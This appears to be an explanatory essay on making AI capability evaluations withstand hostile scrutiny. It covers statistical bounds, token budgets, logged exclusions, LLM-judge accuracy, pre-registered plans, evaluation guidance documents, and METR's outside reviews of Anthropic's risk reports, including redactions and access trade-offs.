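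A court may examine the result years later, when the model no longer runs and the staff have left. Lawyers will ask who made each record and when. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, US federal judges can also consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. An LLM judge has no known error rate if nobody has compared its scores with human labels.

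### Cross-examining an invented report

Suppose a report on a model's ability to break into software says "the model solved 3 of 40 tasks, below the 20% threshold". The observed rate is 7.5%, but whether the data support the claim at 95% confidence depends on whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided. The exact two-sided interval runs from 1.6% to 20.4%, which includes the threshold, while the exact one-sided upper bound is 18.3%, which is below it.

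The two methods disagree because they allow different risks of clearing a model by luck. A model that truly solves 20% of such tasks would solve three or fewer out of 40 about 2.8% of the time, which is below the 5% risk the one-sided bound allows but above the 2.5% the two-sided interval allows.

A one-sided bound is reasonable for an upper-bound claim, but a critic can ask whether the evaluator chose it before or after counting the successes. A dated analysis plan would show which. Without one, the critic can fairly insist on the stricter two-sided interval.

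Even with the one-sided bound, a critic could overturn the verdict by finding just one success that the evaluator missed, because the bound for 4 of 40 is 21.4%. A developer disputing the opposite claim, that these three successes prove the model can break into software, would have to discredit all three.

A hostile reviewer might first question the token budget. Suppose each run was capped at 2 million tokens, and nine of the 37 failed runs ended at the cap. If a larger budget would have turned even one of those nine into a success, the claim that the model can't do any of the tasks is false at that budget. The evaluator could use the transcripts and token counts to identify the runs that the cap cut short, then rerun those tasks with more tokens.

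The critic would also ask about missing runs. Suppose the evaluator dropped six of the original 46 tasks because the test environment crashed. If the model would have solved one of the six, the result would be 4 of 46 and the upper bound 18.8%, still under the threshold. If it would have solved two, the bound would be 21.5%, over the threshold. A log of every run, with the reason for each exclusion and the time of the decision, would show whether the evaluator excluded successes and failures by the same rules. Fixing the environment and rerunning the six tasks would be better.

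If an LLM judge did the scoring, it may have missed a success. Suppose it recognises a fraction s of genuine successes and never passes a failure. The upper bound on the true success rate is then

18.3% / s

which is below 20% only if s is at least about 0.91. Three successes are far too few to establish that. But with only 37 recorded failures, a person can simply check them all, and the judge's log would let the critic see its instructions and its verdict on each run.

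If the set-up produces 95% of the successes that better elicitation would, and the judge detects 95% of those, the bound rises from 18.3% to 18.3% / (0.95 × 0.95), or 20.2%.

Finally, the critic would ask whether the 40 tasks are independent. Suppose they come from eight software packages, with five tasks each, and results within a package have a correlation of 0.2. The 40 tasks then give about as much information as 22 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 24%. A correlation of about 0.06 would be enough to raise the bound to 20%, and Qiu measured correlations from 0.04 to 0.74. A list of each task's source would let the critic repeat the calculation.

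### What each safeguard prevents

**An analysis plan written in advance** prevents the evaluator from choosing the method that gives the preferred answer. For the invented report, the plan would state the threshold and the reason for it, the type of bound, the token budget, the rule for exclusions and the method for checking the judge. Writing it would also show that 40 tasks are too few. The claim requires three or fewer successes, and a model with a true success rate of 7.5% would meet that requirement only 65% of the time, while one with a true rate of 10% would meet it 42% of the time.

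The evaluator also has to prove when they wrote the plan. If it is too sensitive to publish, they can publish its hash, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone edits it. This proves that the plan existed by that date, but an evaluator could still publish hashes of several plans and later reveal only the convenient one. Registering a single plan with an outside body prevents that.

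**Frozen test tasks** guard against the charge that the evaluator swapped tasks or tuned the set-up to them. A hash of the tasks lets a reviewer with permission to see them confirm that nobody has changed them. NAAIMES recommends numbering each version of an evaluation to show whether the latest change fixed a bug or altered the design.

**Logged exclusions** prevent an evaluator from quietly dropping inconvenient runs. NAAIMES advises tagging each run as debugging, development or final. The evaluator should add the tag before the run starts, since otherwise they could label a disappointing final run as debugging.

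**Released transcripts** let a developer check whether the successes were genuine and a critic check whether the failures were fair. They can also reveal harms that the score misses. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* describes how Princeton researchers used transcripts to check whether customer service agents followed rules such as charging the correct amount. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which the accuracy scores could not have shown.

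A second team can rescore the original transcripts to test the scoring, rerun the same tasks to see how much luck affected the result, or write new tasks to see whether the finding depended on the old ones.

The second team could fail to confirm a correct claim by chance. If the true success rate is 7.5%, it has a 35% chance of finding four or more successes in 40 new tasks. Combining the two results is therefore better than checking whether each one passes. With 6 successes in 80 tasks, the upper bound on the success rate is about 14%, and the claim would hold even if the critic found three more successes.

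**Stated limits** keep a report from claiming more than its evidence supports, so a reviewer has less to refute. The invented report could read: "With this scaffold and up to 2 million tokens per run, the model solved 3 of 40 tasks. If the tasks are independent and representative, its success rate is below 18.3% with 95% confidence. Nine runs reached the token limit." This wording makes clear that the result is little evidence of what an attacker could do with 50 million tokens. A developer who wants to rule out that risk has to run another test.

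### What the main documents ask for

Three documents cover much of this ground, but they differ in scope and force.

| | NIST AI 800-2 | NAAIMES best practice | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Draft, January 2026; voluntary | Guidance, July 2026 | Commitments by companies that sign it |
| Scope | Automated benchmarks for models and agents | Mainly automated capability tests using existing benchmarks | Model evaluations under the safety and security chapter |
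| Main demands | Statistical analysis, shared details and data, qualified claims | Separate test tasks, full logs, validated judges, reported uncertainty | Internal validity, external validity, reproducibility |
| Transcripts | Release is an "emerging practice" | Evaluators should keep them | Not named as a separate demand in the summary by NAAIMES |

NIST wrote its draft mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems. It appears not to have published a final version since comments closed on 31 March 2026. The Princeton researchers support the draft's advice on qualified claims but want NIST to add a warning that a single run can't establish that a model does something reliably. They also want NIST to treat transcript release as a prerequisite for safety evaluations of agents.

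NAAIMES is the most specific about records. It asks evaluators to keep separate logs of the model's work and the judge's assessments, and to record the model version, the provider, the exact code version and all settings. It also asks them to record each change they make during elicitation and its effect. With these records, the evaluator could answer most of the critic's questions about the invented report.

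NAAIMES leaves the interpretation of results out of scope, so it doesn't help decide whether a result of 3 out of 40 supports a claim of "below 20%". It tells evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, but not to fix the threshold or the type of interval. It also says it is an open question which practices an evaluator with few resources should prioritize.

The EU code's three requirements are goals, and a company and its critics can disagree about whether a test meets them. In the invented report, the judge's errors are a problem of internal validity, and the small token budget is one of external validity. Reproducibility is harder to define, because an honest repeat with new tasks could easily give the opposite verdict. A better requirement is that the repeat be statistically consistent with the original.

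*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer and to give confidence intervals in almost all cases. But its suggestion that there may be no statistical reason to think one model is better when two models' intervals overlap could mislead. Suppose one model solves 83 of 100 questions and another solves the same 83 plus eight more. Their 95% intervals overlap (74% to 89% and 84% to 95%), but if the models were equally good, all eight questions on which they differ would go to the same model less than 1% of the time. A developer could misuse the overlap rule to dismiss good evidence that its new model is more dangerous than the last.

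### How outside review works in practice

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best-documented example of outside scrutiny. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Its criticisms included a survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommended a larger sample and finer response options, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

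METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) examined the August edition of the report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public and private versions of the August report also differed, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".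 As in the invented report, readers of the public version could tell which side of the threshold the result fell on, but not how close it was.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found in its main benchmark analysis that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. If METR had followed a plan with only one analysis, readers would not have seen how much the estimate depended on the choice of analysis. A good plan therefore also lists the alternative analyses that the evaluator will report.

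Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

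METR worked under quite different terms in its other 2026 reviews of Anthropic. The table draws on *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026), a pre-release evaluation (METR, 2026), and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

| Review | What METR had | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
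| March: sabotage risk | The unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions | Kept five passages of its own report from the public |
| September: Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and 10 business days with the model | Could review and edit METR's summary, which METR then approved |
| October: misalignment risk | The internal report only | Could veto or redact the review, but removed nothing |
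| November: research acceleration | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redacted most of the key evidence |

METR saw the most in its November review, which was also the one the public could check least. Four reviews of one company on different subjects can't establish a general rule, but it is easy to see why a reviewer's access might conflict with public checking. The data that best answer a reviewer's question are often the data competitors most want.

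Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make outside access useful, now that key AI companies have committed to it. METR's access in November produced an expert opinion but only some of the evidence behind it, so a hostile reviewer who distrusts METR can't check the rest. The opinion is still valuable, particularly since METR publicly disagreed with the company about the threshold.

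It helps to state clearly whether redactions affect a report's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. Readers can then tell which conclusions to treat with more caution. Evaluators can also show the full evidence to a second reviewer or to a body that can demand it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get the report, but wants Congress to see the full version and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

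Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. Tests of the final model come too late to catch dangers that arise while the company is using the model internally, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as the model. Apollo has been working to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to benefit if companies agree. METR's experience partly supports the argument, since outsiders with only the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to two. But embedded evaluators may become more dependent on the company they evaluate.

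### What the safeguards cost

METR's November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks. METR had Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days. A second team could rerun a small test in that time, but it could hardly write and validate a new one. Evaluators can reduce the delay by preparing the plan, tasks and scoring before the model is ready. Some replication can also wait until after release if the developer can reverse the release.

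Tasks about weapons or cyberattacks can contain information that is dangerous to publish, and a full account of how testers bypassed a model's safeguards would show others how to do it. ISED distinguishes between what evaluators share with the public, with trusted bodies such as governments, and with the developer. For hazardous tests, it recommends publishing how the evaluators built and validated the tasks, perhaps with harmless examples, and letting only vetted people see the real tasks. A government institute can then check the test, but outside critics still have to trust the institute.

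**Leakage.** Published tasks can leak into the training data of later models. ISED therefore recommends keeping some tasks private and comparing scores on the public and private tasks. It suggests that only withholding a large share would greatly reduce the risk. The comparison needs many tasks. With 100 public and 100 private questions and a score near 50%, an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting leakage only if it raises the public score by about 20 points.

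A neutral body can hold the private tasks for everyone. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary NIST programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. NIST warned against reading too much into the early results, because the programme starts with only a few datasets and tasks.

An evaluator can satisfy a checklist in form only, with a vague plan, unreadable logs and a second team that repeats the first one's mistakes. Rules on independence have the same weakness. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the employment check in AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, misses recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that the standard can't deal with an evaluator's fear of losing access to future models.

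That fear is reasonable even when an evaluator isn't paid, as METR wasn't in November. But a conflict of interest is a reason to check a result, and doesn't show that the result is wrong. A good check is to pick runs at random and trace each one from the published score back to the transcript. If an evaluator has mis-scored 10 of 200 runs, a reviewer who checks 30 of them this way has about an 81% chance of finding at least one error, provided the reviewer chooses the runs and recognises any mistakes in them.
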